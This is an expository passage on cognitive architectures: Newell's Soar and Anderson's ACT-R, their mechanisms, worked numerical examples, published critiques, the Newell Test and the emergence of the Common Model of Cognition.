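Newell responded to his 1973 complaint in the William James Lectures, which he gave to Harvard's psychology department in 1987. In the eight lectures he argued that the field was ready for theories covering the whole of human cognition. He published the lectures in 1990 as *Unified Theories of Cognition*. Most of the book is about one candidate, Soar, which is both a theory of the mind and a working computer program.

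Newell meant the program literally, and a program, unlike a metaphor, can give a wrong answer. In her memoir, *This Could Be Important*, McCorduck recalls that he objected to people who treated the computer as only a metaphor, because that would "keep the mind safe from analysis".

### The case for a single theory

By then psychology had plenty of good small theories, which Newell called microtheories. Psycholinguists, for example, had several explanations of why most people reject the sentence "Without her contributions failed to come in", although it is grammatical. Other psychologists had explanations of Sternberg's straight line. Both kinds of theory needed an account of short-term memory, but it did not have to be the same one.

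Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom (1996), in *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition*, compare the result to a jigsaw in which each theorist has cut up a different part of the picture, sometimes overlapping with someone else's. The pieces ought to fit, because a single mind produces all the behaviour, but nobody can tell whether they will until somebody tries to assemble them.

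A single theory is also harder to adjust to fit the data. If twenty microtheories have three free parameters each, theorists can set sixty parameters in all, three for each set of data. A unified theory with six parameters must fit all twenty sets with the same six values, and changing one to improve the fit to typing may spoil the fit to memory search.

Newell did not think psychologists should reject a unified theory over a failed prediction, because so much else depends on the theory. Many psychologists disliked this view. Newell compared theories to graduate students, whom a department tries hard not to flunk out once it has admitted them.

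### The time scale of human action

Newell's most general constraint on a theory of the mind was time. He arranged human actions on a scale where each level takes roughly ten times as long as the one below, because an action at one level consists of several steps at the level below.

| Time | What happens | Newell's name for the range |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 milliseconds | A small circuit of neurons does its work | Biological |
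| About 100 milliseconds | A person makes the simplest deliberate choice | Cognitive |
| About 1 second | A person carries out a simple operation, such as responding to a signal | Cognitive |
| About 10 seconds | A person completes a small task, such as choosing a routine chess move | Cognitive |
| Minutes to hours | A person works through a problem | Rational |
| Days and longer | People work together | Social |

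People can do something recognisably intelligent in about a second. A neural circuit takes about a hundredth of a second per step, so the mind has time for only about a hundred steps in a row. This limit, which most AI programs never had to meet, rules out any theory that needs ten thousand such steps to answer a simple question, even if its answers are always right.

Over minutes and hours, people have time to use most of what they know, so an observer can often predict what they will do from their goals and knowledge alone. The effects of the underlying mental machinery are clearest in behaviour that takes between a tenth of a second and ten seconds. Newell therefore relied heavily on reaction times, although he had complained about the way psychologists used them.

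In Soar, one round of rules takes about 10 milliseconds and one decision about 100. Sternberg's subjects took 435 milliseconds to respond with one digit in memory, which is long enough for about four decisions. Each extra digit added only 38 milliseconds, which is too short for even one. Newell's figures are only orders of magnitude, but the comparison suggests that rules carry out the search without a separate decision to check each digit.

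### Problem spaces and decisions

Soar began as an AI project. According to *In Pursuit of Mind*, Newell decided in the autumn of 1981 to write a tool for Carnegie Mellon's introductory AI course, partly as an excuse to learn the programming language Lisp. He ran out of time and recruited a student, John Laird. They called the system SOR, for "state, operator, and result", and soon renamed it Soar. Another student, Paul Rosenbloom, had been studying practice with Newell. In 1983 the three made Soar the centre of their research, and after friendly taunting from a colleague they used it to rebuild part of an expert system that configured computers. They noticed only later how much Soar had in common with human thinking.

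A *problem space* is a set of possible situations, called states, together with the operators that change one state into another. In chess, the states are arrangements of the pieces and the operators are legal moves. Newell hypothesised that all goal-directed behaviour is a search through problem spaces.

Lehman and colleagues explain the rest with a baseball pitcher, Joe Rookie. Joe's goal is to get the batter out, and the operators in his pitching space are the kinds of pitch he can throw. Because he is working in that space, he does not consider unrelated actions, such as doing his laundry. His long-term knowledge consists of if-then rules, and his working memory holds the current goal, problem space, state and operator.

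Soar chooses an operator in a *decision cycle*, which has two phases. In the first, every rule that matches working memory fires at once. The results may cause other rules to match, so rules fire in waves until no more match. Rules can add facts to the state, but they cannot choose an operator. They can only suggest operators or express preferences between them. In the second phase, a fixed procedure compares the suggestions and picks one.

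When a left-handed batter comes up, the cycle goes like this:

1. In the first wave, a rule records that the batter is left-handed.
2. In the second, one rule suggests a curve ball and another suggests a fast ball.
3. In the third, a rule states that the curve ball is better if both are on offer.
4. No more rules match, so Soar selects the curve ball. In the next cycle, another rule sends the command to Joe's arm.

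Soar fires every matching rule, so it doesn't need the order of priority that modellers kept rearranging in earlier production systems. But modellers must still write the rules that express preferences, which moves much of their freedom from the architecture to the task model.

### Impasses and chunking

Suppose Joe lacks the rule that prefers the curve ball. Soar now has two suggestions and no way to choose between them. This is called an *impasse*. Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985) distinguish four kinds in *Chunking in Soar*. These impasses occur when the rules suggest no change, when several options tie, when the rules rank each of two options above the other, and when the rules reject every option.

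When Soar reaches an impasse, it creates a *subgoal* to find the missing knowledge. It works on the subgoal in another problem space, using the same decision cycle, and if it gets stuck again, it creates a further subgoal below the first. Once something resolves the impasse, the subgoal disappears. For example, the catcher might signal for a particular pitch, and Joe would no longer need to think about which one to throw.

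Without a signal, Joe tries to remember how each pitch has worked before. The model copies features of the present situation into the subgoal one at a time, in random order, until they trigger a memory. Joe remembers that a left-handed batter hit a fast ball for a home run on another windy day, so he prefers the curve ball.

Soar then stores the result as a new rule, called a *chunk*. To form the "if" part, it traces which features of the original situation contributed to the answer, in this case the wind, the left-handed batter and the availability of both pitches. The rule leaves out the batter's name and the score because Joe's reasoning did not depend on them. The next time these conditions occur, the rule fires in the first phase of the decision cycle, and no impasse arises.

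Newell and his colleagues claimed that chunking is constant and unintentional. In the 1996 version, chunking was Soar's only way of changing long-term memory, so every other kind of learning had to build on it. The rules it produces can be wrong. In one example, the model learns from a single home run not to throw fast balls to left-handers on windy days, and Lehman and colleagues accept that it may have generalised too far.

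### The same puzzle twice

Laird and colleagues published a complete record of Soar's decisions on a small part of the Eight Puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three frame with one empty cell. The starting rows are 2 3 1, then an empty cell followed by 8 4, then 7 6 5. Soar first has to get the empty cell into the centre. Sliding the 8 to the left does this in one move, but Soar has only the rules of the puzzle to work from.

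| Decisions | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Soar takes up the goal, a problem space for placing one tile at a time, and the starting layout |
| 4 | It selects the operator "put the empty cell in place" |
| 5–7 | No rule carries out this operator. The impasse leads to a subgoal, in the space of single slides |
| 8–10 | Three tiles could slide into the empty cell, and nothing favours any of them. The tie leads to a second subgoal |
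| 11 | Soar selects the operator "evaluate sliding the 8 left" |
| 12–16 | No rule gives the value. In a third subgoal Soar tries the slide on an imagined board, and it works |
| 17–18 | Soar slides the 8 in the space of single slides |
| 19–20 | It accepts the new layout and turns to tile 1 |

By luck, Soar tried the 8 first. If it had started with another tile, it would have reached another tie on the imagined board and searched deeper.

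Each of the three subgoals can produce a chunk. The chunk from the first carries out "put the empty cell in place" directly, so when Soar meets the same layout again, it skips decisions 5 to 18. The job then takes 6 decisions instead of 20, which at a tenth of a second per decision is 0.6 seconds instead of 2.

Soar also had a second setting, in which it learned only from subgoals that had needed no further subgoal of their own. On the first run that is only the third subgoal, and each later run allows learning one level higher. The published record implies these totals:

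| Run | Learning from every subgoal | Learning from the lowest subgoal only |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20 decisions | 20 decisions |
| Second | 6 | 15 |
| Third | 6 | 11 |
| Fourth | 6 | 6 |

The first setting gives a sudden jump, and the second gives a gradual improvement, which looks more like human practice. Laird and colleagues wrote that they did not know which would prove better, so they kept both.

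### The power law of practice

Chunking came out of Newell's work on practice. In 1979 he agreed to write about it for a Carnegie symposium, and he and Rosenbloom found that improvement followed the same curve in task after task:

T = B × N^−α

Here T is the time taken on attempt number N, B is the time taken on the first attempt, and α (alpha) sets how quickly practice helps. With B at 10 seconds and α at 0.3, the times are

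| Attempt | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 10 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

At first, nine more attempts halve the time. The next halving takes 90 more, and the one after that takes 900. People keep improving long after they stop making mistakes, but ever more slowly.

In *Learning by Chunking*, Rosenbloom and Newell (1982) tested an explanation on a task by the psychologist Robert Seibel. A person sees ten lights, some of them on, and presses the buttons that correspond to the lit ones. There are 1,023 combinations with at least one light on. Seibel's data covered 76,725 trials, enough to go through every combination 75 times, and the response times followed a power law.

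In the model, practice builds small patterns of lights and buttons into larger ones, and a trial takes 13 cycles plus 31 for every pattern used. A trial takes 261 cycles with eight patterns, 137 with four, 75 with two and 44 with one, so each doubling in pattern size saves half as much as the one before. The gains also shrink because larger patterns are useful less often. A particular arrangement of two lights turns up in about a quarter of the trials, but a particular arrangement of all ten turns up only once in 1,023.

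The simulated times followed a power law over 72,633 trials, as the theory predicted, but two things weaken this support. The full program was slow and ran only nine trials with five lights, so Rosenbloom and Newell estimated the rest with a simplified version. And if the model had learned at every opportunity, it would have mastered the whole task in three or four passes through the combinations. They let it learn on only one opportunity in a hundred, a rate they chose to slow it down, so the shape of the curve is better evidence for chunking than the speed of learning.

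A later test with Soar itself had a similar problem. *Rule Learning and the Power Law* compares a Soar model of a scheduling task with 14 people doing the same task. The model broadly fitted their solution times and learning, but the task was easier for the model, and it improved faster. If Soar learns from everything it works out, the model must be missing something that slows people down.

The law is also less regular than Newell hoped. *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) followed people's performance on a simple assembly task over a long period and found slumps and breakthroughs that were departures from the curve. The researchers traced one slump to a mismatch between the person's level of skill and their surroundings. People may also change their method as they practise, and a smooth power law can hide the switch. Newell gave a similar warning about averages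 in 1973.

### What the book covers

Practice was one of ten topics. Newell (1992), in *Précis of Unified theories of cognition*, gives the others:

- immediate responses, including Sternberg's memory task and the effect of how naturally a response matches its signal
- typing from a written text
- memory for particular events
- puzzles in which letters stand for digits, as in SEND + MORE = MONEY
- syllogisms, in which people draw a conclusion from two statements such as "All artists are beekeepers"
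- checking whether a sentence is true, and following instructions
- the way children change their predictions about which side of a balance beam will drop.

For the letter puzzles, Newell and a student, Olin Shivers, went back to the old records of people thinking aloud, and Soar matched those people more closely than the General Problem Solver had. The work on following instructions took up Newell's third remedy of 1973.

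Newell admitted that the treatments varied in depth and adequacy. Laird and Rosenbloom go further and call Soar "in many ways a weak vessel" for the attempt, because in 1987 it could hardly interact with its surroundings and most of the psychological models were unfinished. Newell's students produced several of the results to meet the lecture deadline.

### Newell's criteria

A theory that covers everything needs some standard for "everything". Newell published a list of what a theory of the mind has to account for in 1980 and revised it for the book. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, give it as twelve requirements. The mind must

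1. behave in almost any way that its environment demands
2. work in real time
3. act rationally, which means effectively and adaptively
4. use vast amounts of knowledge about the environment
5. cope with errors, the unexpected and the unknown
6. combine different kinds of knowledge
7. use language
8. be aware of itself and have a sense of self
9. learn from its environment
10. acquire abilities as it develops
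11. be something that evolution could produce
12. be something that a brain could implement.

The first item, "behave flexibly as a function of the environment", sounds almost empty in the book, but Anderson and Lebiere (2003) point out in *The Newell Test for a theory of cognition* that it had an exact meaning in 1980. Newell meant that a mind must be computationally universal, or able in principle to carry out any computation. Anderson and Lebiere also turned the list into a way of grading theories, the Newell Test.

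Soar was strongest on the items on the list that an AI researcher would think of first, such as flexible and goal-directed behaviour. It offered much less on development, evolution and the self. The list is useful partly because people working on a single experiment have no reason to think about most of it.

### Objections and replies

In 1992 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Newell's summary of the book with replies from other researchers. In one reply, *Problem spaces, language and connectionism* (1992), the philosopher Patrick Suppes doubted that problem spaces were as significant as Newell claimed. He suggested that the mind may consist of many separate modules, only a few of which search problem spaces, and offered language learning as a strong candidate for a module of its own. He also thought that Newell's account left out too many details.

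Lehman and colleagues accept that the mind may be modular, so language and problem solving might use different mechanisms. They prefer to look for the smallest set of mechanisms that serves all of cognition and see how much it can explain. This is a reasonable research strategy, but it gives no reason to expect the mind to be built that way.

Work on mimicry by James Townsend, another of the commentators, creates a particular difficulty for Soar. Soar fires its rules in parallel but makes its decisions one at a time. Either process might produce a rising line of reaction times, so such a line is poor evidence that Soar divides the work between them correctly.

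Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice made the most sustained criticism in *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995). They thought Newell had not shown how to avoid the problems that overtook psychology's grand theories of the 1930s, though they did not reject unified theories as such. They concluded that Soar was poorly specified as a theory and did not survive close empirical testing.

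They also raised the problem of *irrelevant specification*. A program will not run until its author has settled every detail, including many that the theory does not address, and a reader cannot easily tell which details are claims about the mind. For example, one of Soar's two settings for learning in the Eight Puzzle predicts sudden improvement and the other predicts gradual improvement. If people improve in only one of these ways, Soar's designers should have fixed the setting as part of the theory. If modellers may choose whichever setting fits, it is a free parameter.

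Newell thought theories deserve patience, and Soar went through many versions. A theory treated this way can improve for decades, but it becomes even harder to say what result would count against it, because a supporter can always hope that the next version will fix a failed prediction.

This freedom was sometimes large. Newell and Thad Polk wrote software to find the settings that best matched a model to people's answers, and used it on models with more than ten billion possible combinations of settings, which takes only thirty-four yes-or-no choices. Some of this freedom is legitimate, since people do use different methods, and only a few of the choices mattered for any one task. But Newell had criticised Atkinson and Shiffrin for inventing new control processes for each task, and his critics could fairly ask how different his own approach was.

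Newell's main answer was that he was not defending Soar as the truth. He wanted several unified theories to compete, and in 1992 he proposed a game of "Anything you can do, I can do", in which each theory must match its rivals' successes. He compared this to the high jump, where a rising bar determines who may enter. Anderson's ACT* had set the first height, and Newell thought Soar had cleared it.

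He died that July, so his colleagues made most of the later defence. Lehman and colleagues sum up their position as behaviour = architecture × content. An architecture predicts nothing until someone adds knowledge, so the test is whether theories built on the same architecture can work together. They agree that Soar allows many ways of organising the same knowledge, and suggest that some of this flexibility may be needed because people differ.

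Their best evidence is a model of the NASA test director, who helps coordinate the launch of the space shuttle. The team that built it reused two existing Soar theories, one of language and one of visual attention. According to the language theory, the sound of speech fades quickly and listeners work out its meaning word by word, so the team could not let the director finish another job before starting to listen. The language theory's developers in turn had to change it permanently, because they had built it to understand sentences in isolation and it now had to work while the director was doing something else.

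This is close to what Newell had asked for in 1973. It shows that two theories can constrain each other, although both could still be wrong. Lehman and colleagues acknowledged that most Soar models shared only the architecture, and that a true unified theory would need all of them to run together in one system.

### Soar since Newell

In 1985 Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell set out to test whether one simple learning mechanism, chunking, could be enough. They contrasted Soar with ACT*, which had six. Soar now has several too. Laird's *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) describes reinforcement learning, which adjusts preferences according to rewards, along with separate memories for facts and for past events and a system for spatial and visual images. Soar still uses chunking, but its designers have in practice given up the idea that chunking alone could be enough.

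Newell would still recognise Soar's core. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) describes an architecture in which rules still fire in parallel and propose operators, and an impasse still creates a new state in which to resolve it. An impasse now arises only when the rules propose no operator, cannot choose between several, or cannot carry out the one selected.

Soar has done less well at acquiring the vast knowledge on Newell's list. One summary, *Soar (A. Newell et al.)*, says the theory implies that people learn about one chunk every two seconds. At that rate, a person awake for 16 hours would learn nearly 29,000 chunks. A 1992 Soar program learned more than 10,000 rules without slowing down, which was impressive engineering but equals less than six hours of human learning at that rate. *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind* (2018) objects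 that Soar's programs still come without general knowledge, and that its developers had reported no progress on this.

*NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to turn descriptions in ordinary language into Soar rules, which modellers have always written by hand. This could make Soar much easier to use as an AI system, but it would not help the psychological theory much, because people do not get their rules from a language model.

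Other recent work draws on Soar for ideas about the mind. *Emotions are Recognized Patterns of Cognitive Operations in Closed Control Loops* (2025) connects surprise, nervousness and relief with the stages of meeting and resolving an impasse, and proposes that Soar could have emotions if it had a module to recognise these patterns. *Nested Episodic State Topology (NEST)* (2026) translates problem spaces, impasses and chunks into operations on a graph (a network of points and links), and treats Soar's control cycle as a special case. These are arguments about how to describe Soar, and neither translation is a test against human behaviour.

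Researchers now use Soar mainly to build AI systems. Laird co-founded a company to commercialise it, and its best-known application, TacAir-Soar, flew simulated military aircraft. Laird still presents Soar as an attempt at a unified theory of cognition, but describes its structure as "inspired by the human mind", a weaker claim than saying that it reproduces human reaction times. Psychologists who want an architecture that predicts people's response times and error rates choose ACT-R more often than Soar. ACT-R is the successor to the theory that Newell said had set the standard.

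## ACT-R and the attempt to agree on one architecture

John Anderson began with the theory of long-term memory that he and Gordon Bower published in 1973. By 1976 he had joined a memory for facts to a production system and called the result ACT. ACT* followed in 1983 and ACT-R in 1993. The R stands for "rational", because Anderson had come to think that human memory is well adapted to the way information recurs in the world. Researchers who use ACT-R write a model of an experiment, run it, and compare its response times and errors with those of the human participants.

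### Modules, buffers and one rule at a time

ACT-R divides the mind into modules that can all work at once. One handles vision, another the hands, a third the current goal, and a fourth declarative memory, the memory for facts. Each module has a buffer that holds one item. In the version Anderson, Bothell and colleagues describe in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, the if-then rules respond only to what is in the buffers. A fact in declarative memory therefore has no effect on behaviour until a rule requests it and it arrives in a buffer.

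ACT-R compares all its rules with the buffers simultaneously but can fire only one at a time, and each firing takes about 50 milliseconds. In Soar, every matching rule fires.

Suppose a child is adding 531 and 248 and has written the 9 in the units column. Anderson, Reder and Lebiere (1996) give a rule for the next step, which applies when the goal is to fill in a column, the column contains two digits, and memory supplies their sum. In later versions of ACT-R, memory is a separate module, so this step takes two rules. The first rule takes 50 milliseconds and requests the sum of 3 and 4 from memory. Retrieving the fact that 3 + 4 = 7 might take another 300 milliseconds. The second rule, which also takes 50 milliseconds, sends the hand the command to write 7. The command is sent after 400 milliseconds in total, and by then the eyes may already have moved to the next column.

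ACT-R can learn by merging two such rules into one. The new rule makes the hand write 7 whenever the model sees a 3 and a 4 to be added, without looking up the sum in memory, which saves 350 milliseconds. The new rule resembles one of Soar's chunks, but ACT-R's users call the items in declarative memory "chunks".

When several rules match, ACT-R tends to select the one with the highest utility. In versions from around 2003, utility was the chance that the rule would lead to the goal, multiplied by the value of the goal in seconds, minus the time needed to reach it. For example, a child might either recall a sum, which works 60 percent of the time and takes one second, or count on their fingers, which works 95 percent of the time and takes six.

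| Value of the goal | Recalling | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.60 × 10 − 1 = 5 | 0.95 × 10 − 6 = 3.5 |
| 20 seconds | 0.60 × 20 − 1 = 11 | 0.95 × 20 − 6 = 13 |

A child who cares more about the answer should count. Newell had warned in 1973 that people change their method when the payoff changes, and ACT-R specifies when they should switch. It learns how likely each rule is to succeed and how long it takes from its successes and failures, so the modeller doesn't have to rearrange the rules by hand for every task. Random noise also affects the choice, so ACT-R sometimes chooses the less useful rule.

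Because of its fixed timings, an ACT-R model cannot press a button in response to a light in under 100 milliseconds, and it cannot do mental addition and multiplication together as fast as either one alone. Nor can it remember a long list of digits read out at one per second, unless it has learned special techniques. Anderson and Christian Lebiere, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, count these limits as successes because people seem to share them. They were less sure about language, because in 2003 it was unclear whether an ACT-R model could understand sentences as fast as people do.

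### How memories gain and lose strength

Every item in declarative memory has an activation, which determines how quickly ACT-R can retrieve it and whether it can do so at all. The main part of activation depends on when the model has met the item before:

B = ln(Σ t^−d)

Here *t* is the time in seconds since one of those meetings, *d* is the rate of decay, and Σ means adding up the results for all the meetings. Brasoveanu (2015), in *Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory*, notes that *d* is usually 0.5, so each meeting contributes one divided by the square root of its age. The retrieval time is

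time = F × e^−B

where *F* sets the time scale. Since e^−B is one divided by the sum, the time is simply *F* divided by the sum.

Suppose a person met an item 4, 25 and 100 seconds ago. The square roots of these times are 2, 5 and 10, so the sum of their reciprocals is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8, and the retrieval time is *F* ÷ 0.8, or 1.25 × *F*. The most recent meeting contributes more than half of the sum. After another 100 seconds without meeting the item, the sum falls to 0.26 and the retrieval time rises to 3.9 × *F*.

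*Run ACT-R Simulation*, a web page for running models, sets *F* to 1 second and the retrieval threshold, the lowest activation at which the model can retrieve an item, to 0 by default. After the first three meetings, the item's activation is the logarithm of 0.8, or −0.22. At these settings that corresponds to a retrieval time of 1.25 seconds, but the activation is below the threshold, so the retrieval would fail unless the item's context or random noise raised its activation.

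The equation gives a power law for both forgetting and practice. After a single encounter with an item, retrieval time grows as the square root of the delay, so it doubles when the delay quadruples. If the person encounters the item at regular intervals, the sum grows roughly as the square root of the number of encounters, so quadrupling the practice roughly halves the time. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1999), in *Practice and Retention*, fitted the equation to five experiments in which people had up to 240 trials of practice.

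Newell and Rosenbloom explained the power law of practice by chunking. ACT-R produces a similar curve by strengthening items the person already has. People may do both, but a smooth practice curve does not show which process produced it.

Anderson chose this equation because he thought the sum should equal the odds that the person needs the item now. A sum of 0.8 means odds of 0.8 to 1, or a 44 percent chance. In 1991 he and Lael Schooler checked whether the world behaves like this, using newspaper headlines, speech to children and Anderson's own email. The chance that a word would appear again fell roughly as a power law of the time since it last appeared, much as human memory does. On this view forgetting is useful because it clears away what a person is unlikely to need. This view also answers Newell's complaint that theorists of short-term memory never explained how anyone could function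 with the limits they proposed.

*Understanding ACT-R* (2013), a tutorial by an outsider to the project, is more critical. It objects that ACT-R's literature uses exact terms such as "log odds" without proving that the quantities match those terms. No single text defines ACT-R completely, and important parts, including the treatment of decay, differ between sources without explanation. This matters for testing, because a critic who refutes one version may find that the theory has changed.

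### One theory for remembering lists

Researchers often study memory by showing people a list and testing them on it. In *List Memory*, Anderson, Bothell and colleagues distinguish four kinds of test. In serial recall people repeat the list in order, and in free recall they may use any order. In recognition they say whether a given word was on the list. In implicit tests they do a task that does not require remembering the list, such as completing the beginning of a word, and the experimenter looks for the list's influence on their answers. Psychologists had usually built separate theories for these tests.

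In *An Integrated Theory of List Memory* (1998), Anderson and three colleagues applied ACT-R to serial recall, recognition memory, free recall and implicit memory. Among other results, the model covers forward and backward recall, the effects of list length and practice, and Sternberg's memory-scanning task. Performance on every task depends on the activation of the items in memory that record what was on the list.

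In free recall, one equation can produce a whole pattern of results. People remember the first few and last few words of a list better than those in the middle. In a toy example, ten words appear, one every two seconds, and recall starts two seconds after the last. The person silently repeats the first word four times while the next four arrive, repeats the fifth once and has no time to repeat the tenth.

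| Word | Sum at once | Sum after a further 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.27 | 0.74 |
| Fifth | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Tenth | 0.71 | 0.18 |

In a list of ten words, the first benefits from repetition and the last from being recent. Experimenters found in the 1960s that after 30 seconds spent on something else, the last word loses its advantage but the first keeps it. Psychologists took this as strong evidence for two memories, with the last words held in a short-term store that the distraction emptied. ACT-R produces the same pattern with a single store and one rate of decay, which removes a main argument for two memories but does not settle the question.

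Sternberg's task involves the other part of activation, which comes from the context. Whatever the person is attending to passes activation to related items, and the more items share the source, the less each one gets. In a list of *n* digits, each digit has a 1/*n* chance of being the one needed. If attention is split equally between the test digit and the list, the equations in Brasoveanu's introduction lower each list digit's activation by half the logarithm of *n*, and the retrieval time grows as the square root of *n*.

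The constants below make this curve agree with Sternberg's line for one digit and for six:

| Digits in memory | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sternberg's line (ms) | 435 | 473 | 511 | 549 | 587 | 625 |
| 304 + 131 × √*n* (ms) | 435 | 489 | 531 | 566 | 597 | 625 |

The curve is at most 20 milliseconds from the line, although the model behind it involves no scan of the list. The person makes one retrieval, which takes longer when the list is longer. The full model also accounts for how recently the person rehearsed each digit, which changes the curve's shape somewhat. In experiments on lists of up to twenty items, times rise more gently beyond about six items, which favours a curve. Single retrieval is therefore another candidate explanation, alongside Sternberg's scan, Newell's unpacking and Townsend's shared capacity.

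Anderson and his colleagues reported that they needed little variation in the parameters. The rate of decay stayed at 0.5 throughout, and the total amount of attention available to be shared was also constant. The main parameters that varied between experiments were the noise, the retrieval threshold and the time scale *F*. By 2004 Anderson's group had noticed that the threshold and *F* tend to vary together, so that an item right at the threshold takes about 0.35 seconds to retrieve. If that holds, setting one largely determines the other.

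But a modeller can choose more than the parameters. To explain recall in order, Anderson and Matessa (1997), in *A Production System Theory of Serial Memory*, assumed that people store a list as groups of items, much as they remember a telephone number. The assumption is plausible and fits the data, but it is not part of ACT-R's equations, so the modellers had to add it.

The decay equation also has trouble outside laboratory experiments on list learning. Tehranchi, Oury and Ritter modelled people learning a spreadsheet task with 14 subtasks. Their model fitted the first four trials well as long as the researchers ignored forgetting. When they examined decay, they had to modify the retention equation to match the data.

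### What a good fit shows

In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), the psychologists Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler criticised how theories of this kind win support. They argued that a close match between a theory and the data is weak evidence on its own. A reader also needs to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those results, and whether any other result was ever likely.

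Sternberg's task illustrates all three. A straight line with two free parameters rules out some results, because it cannot fit times that rise and then fall. If each average were uncertain by 50 milliseconds, the data would be too imprecise to separate the line from the curve in the table above, and a good fit to either would mean little. If nobody seriously expected the times to fall as the list grew, correctly predicting that they rise would be only weak support for a theory.

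Roberts and Pashler knew of no lasting theory that had first won support from good fits alone. The psychologists Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe offered six examples. In *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler answered that the three from outside psychology, including Kepler's, showed good practice because it was clear which results would have contradicted the theory. They found flaws in the three from psychology.

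Anderson and Lebiere answered that ACT-R does not fit one experiment at a time, because every step in a model takes a definite time and the same timings have to work in the next experiment. They reported that undergraduates in their classes were building models that predicted people's response times without estimating any parameters from the data. This is a much better reply than another good fit, because a prediction made in advance can fail. Orr and colleagues, including Lebiere, add examples of data that no serious theory of cognition permits, such as memories that become easier to retrieve as time passes. The base-level equation does exclude that, since every term in the sum shrinks with time. But hardly anyone would have expected the opposite, so by Roberts and Pashler's third test, the exclusion gives ACT-R little support.

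In 2015 Veksler, Myers and Gluck proposed measuring a model's flexibility by calculating what proportion of all possible results it can produce. A good fit would be much stronger evidence for a model that can produce 5 percent of them than for one that can produce 90 percent. Evans, Howard and colleagues (2017), in *Model Flexibility Analysis does not measure the persuasiveness of a fit*, replied that the proportion is not a reliable measure of a model's complexity. Roberts, in *Thorstein Veblen and Experimental Psychology* (Science 2.0), thought that the practice he and Pashler had criticised was still common.

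As with Newell's single program for many tasks, the objection is weaker against the shared machinery, such as the 50 milliseconds and the decay rate, than against the rules and the ways of representing a list, which modellers still largely choose for each task.

### Grading by Newell's criteria

Anderson and Lebiere wanted psychologists to judge theories on more than their fit to experiments. In 2003 they proposed a test for each of Newell's twelve criteria where they could, and graded two theories, ACT-R and what they called classical connectionism, which explains behaviour with neural networks.

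| Criterion | What a theory has to do | ACT-R | Connectionism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Compute anything in principle, but with lapses | Better | Mixed |
| Real time | Respond as fast as people | Best | Worse |
| Adaptive behaviour | Produce behaviour that works in the real world | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge | Keep working as its knowledge grows | Mixed | Worse |
| Coping with the unexpected | Survive in changing surroundings | Better | Mixed |
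| Combining knowledge | Make everyday inferences and analogies | Mixed | Worse |
| Language | Take a test of reading | Worse | Better |
| Consciousness | Explain what conscious and unconscious processes are for | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Cover the main kinds of human learning | Better | Better |
| Development | Account for how children change | Worse | Better |
| Evolution | Relate to how the mind evolved | Worst | Worst |
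| Brain | Match its parts to parts of the brain | Worse | Best |

Each grade shows how well a theory meets one criterion compared only with how well the same theory meets the others. Both theories received one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst", so neither could come out ahead overall. Anderson and Lebiere originally planned to give letter grades to ACT-R alone. Reviewers persuaded them that the criteria would mean more if they were applied to a second theory as well, but they then decided it made no sense to grade their own theory in competition with someone else's.

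ACT-R got its best grade for speed, because every ACT-R model predicts times. It got a middling grade for knowledge because most of its models were small. One researcher had loaded a dictionary-like database of more than 400,000 items into ACT-R, but nobody had analysed the result properly. Connectionism did well on the brain and on development, where gradual learning fits the data. It did badly on time, because a network's processing steps have no agreed length in milliseconds.

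The grades are open to doubt because Anderson and Lebiere chose the measures and awarded the marks themselves, although they conceded that they could not credibly judge a contest involving ACT-R. They ranked each theory against itself, which avoids declaring a winner, but they still decided what counted as ACT-R's weakness. They also defined the rival theory, classical connectionism, and several researchers who commented on the article objected that it was too narrow. Stephen Grossberg called it "Carnegie Mellon connectionism", and Francisco Calvo Garzón argued that newer kinds of network would have scored better. Some commentators then graded their own theories, and Anderson and Lebiere declined to dispute the marks.

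Prasad Tadepalli, a computer scientist, went further and doubted that anyone can grade an architecture at all. He compared an architecture to a programming language, in which people can write good and bad programs. His example was a model by Niels Taatgen and Anderson of how children learn the past tense in English. Children often say "went" at first, then "goed", and later return to "went". In the model, a child either recalls a verb's past tense or applies a general rule, and relies on the rule for a while until the exceptions become strong enough to recall. This also explains why irregular verbs tend to be common, because only a verb people meet often keeps enough activation. Tadepalli replied that any system learning from messy examples needs more of them to learn an exception, so the result supports ACT-R no more than it supports many other theories.

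The connectionist James McClelland and his colleagues found a more specific fault in the same model. They pointed out that 59 percent of irregular past tenses in English end in *d* or *t*, as in "kept", much like regular ones. A network uses the same connections for "liked" and "kept", so it benefits from the resemblance. ACT-R fires one rule at a time and has to treat "kept" either as regular or as an unrelated exception. Anderson and Lebiere accepted that the model's account of sounds was too poor and thought a better one would help. The Newell Test was supposed to encourage this kind of criticism, based on a close comparison of a model with the data.

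Richard Young, a psychologist, suggested a way to decide whether the architecture or the modeller deserves credit for a model's fit. He called a task model compliant if it leaves most of the behaviour to the architecture and only nudges it, rather than forcing it to do what the modeller wants. An architecture should need only a compliant task model to do what people find easy, and should need forcing to do what they find hard. That would be a better test than whether an architecture can do something at all, because a determined modeller can force it to do almost anything.

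### The Common Model of Cognition

By the 2010s the builders of the main architectures had been borrowing from one another for decades. Much of ACT-R's account of seeing and moving came from EPIC, an architecture by David Meyer and David Kieras. Soar had gained separate memories for facts and events. In 2017 Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom compared Soar, ACT-R and Sigma, a newer architecture of Rosenbloom's, and described what the three had in common. They called it a standard model of the mind, after the standard model in particle physics, and it later became known as the Common Model of Cognition.

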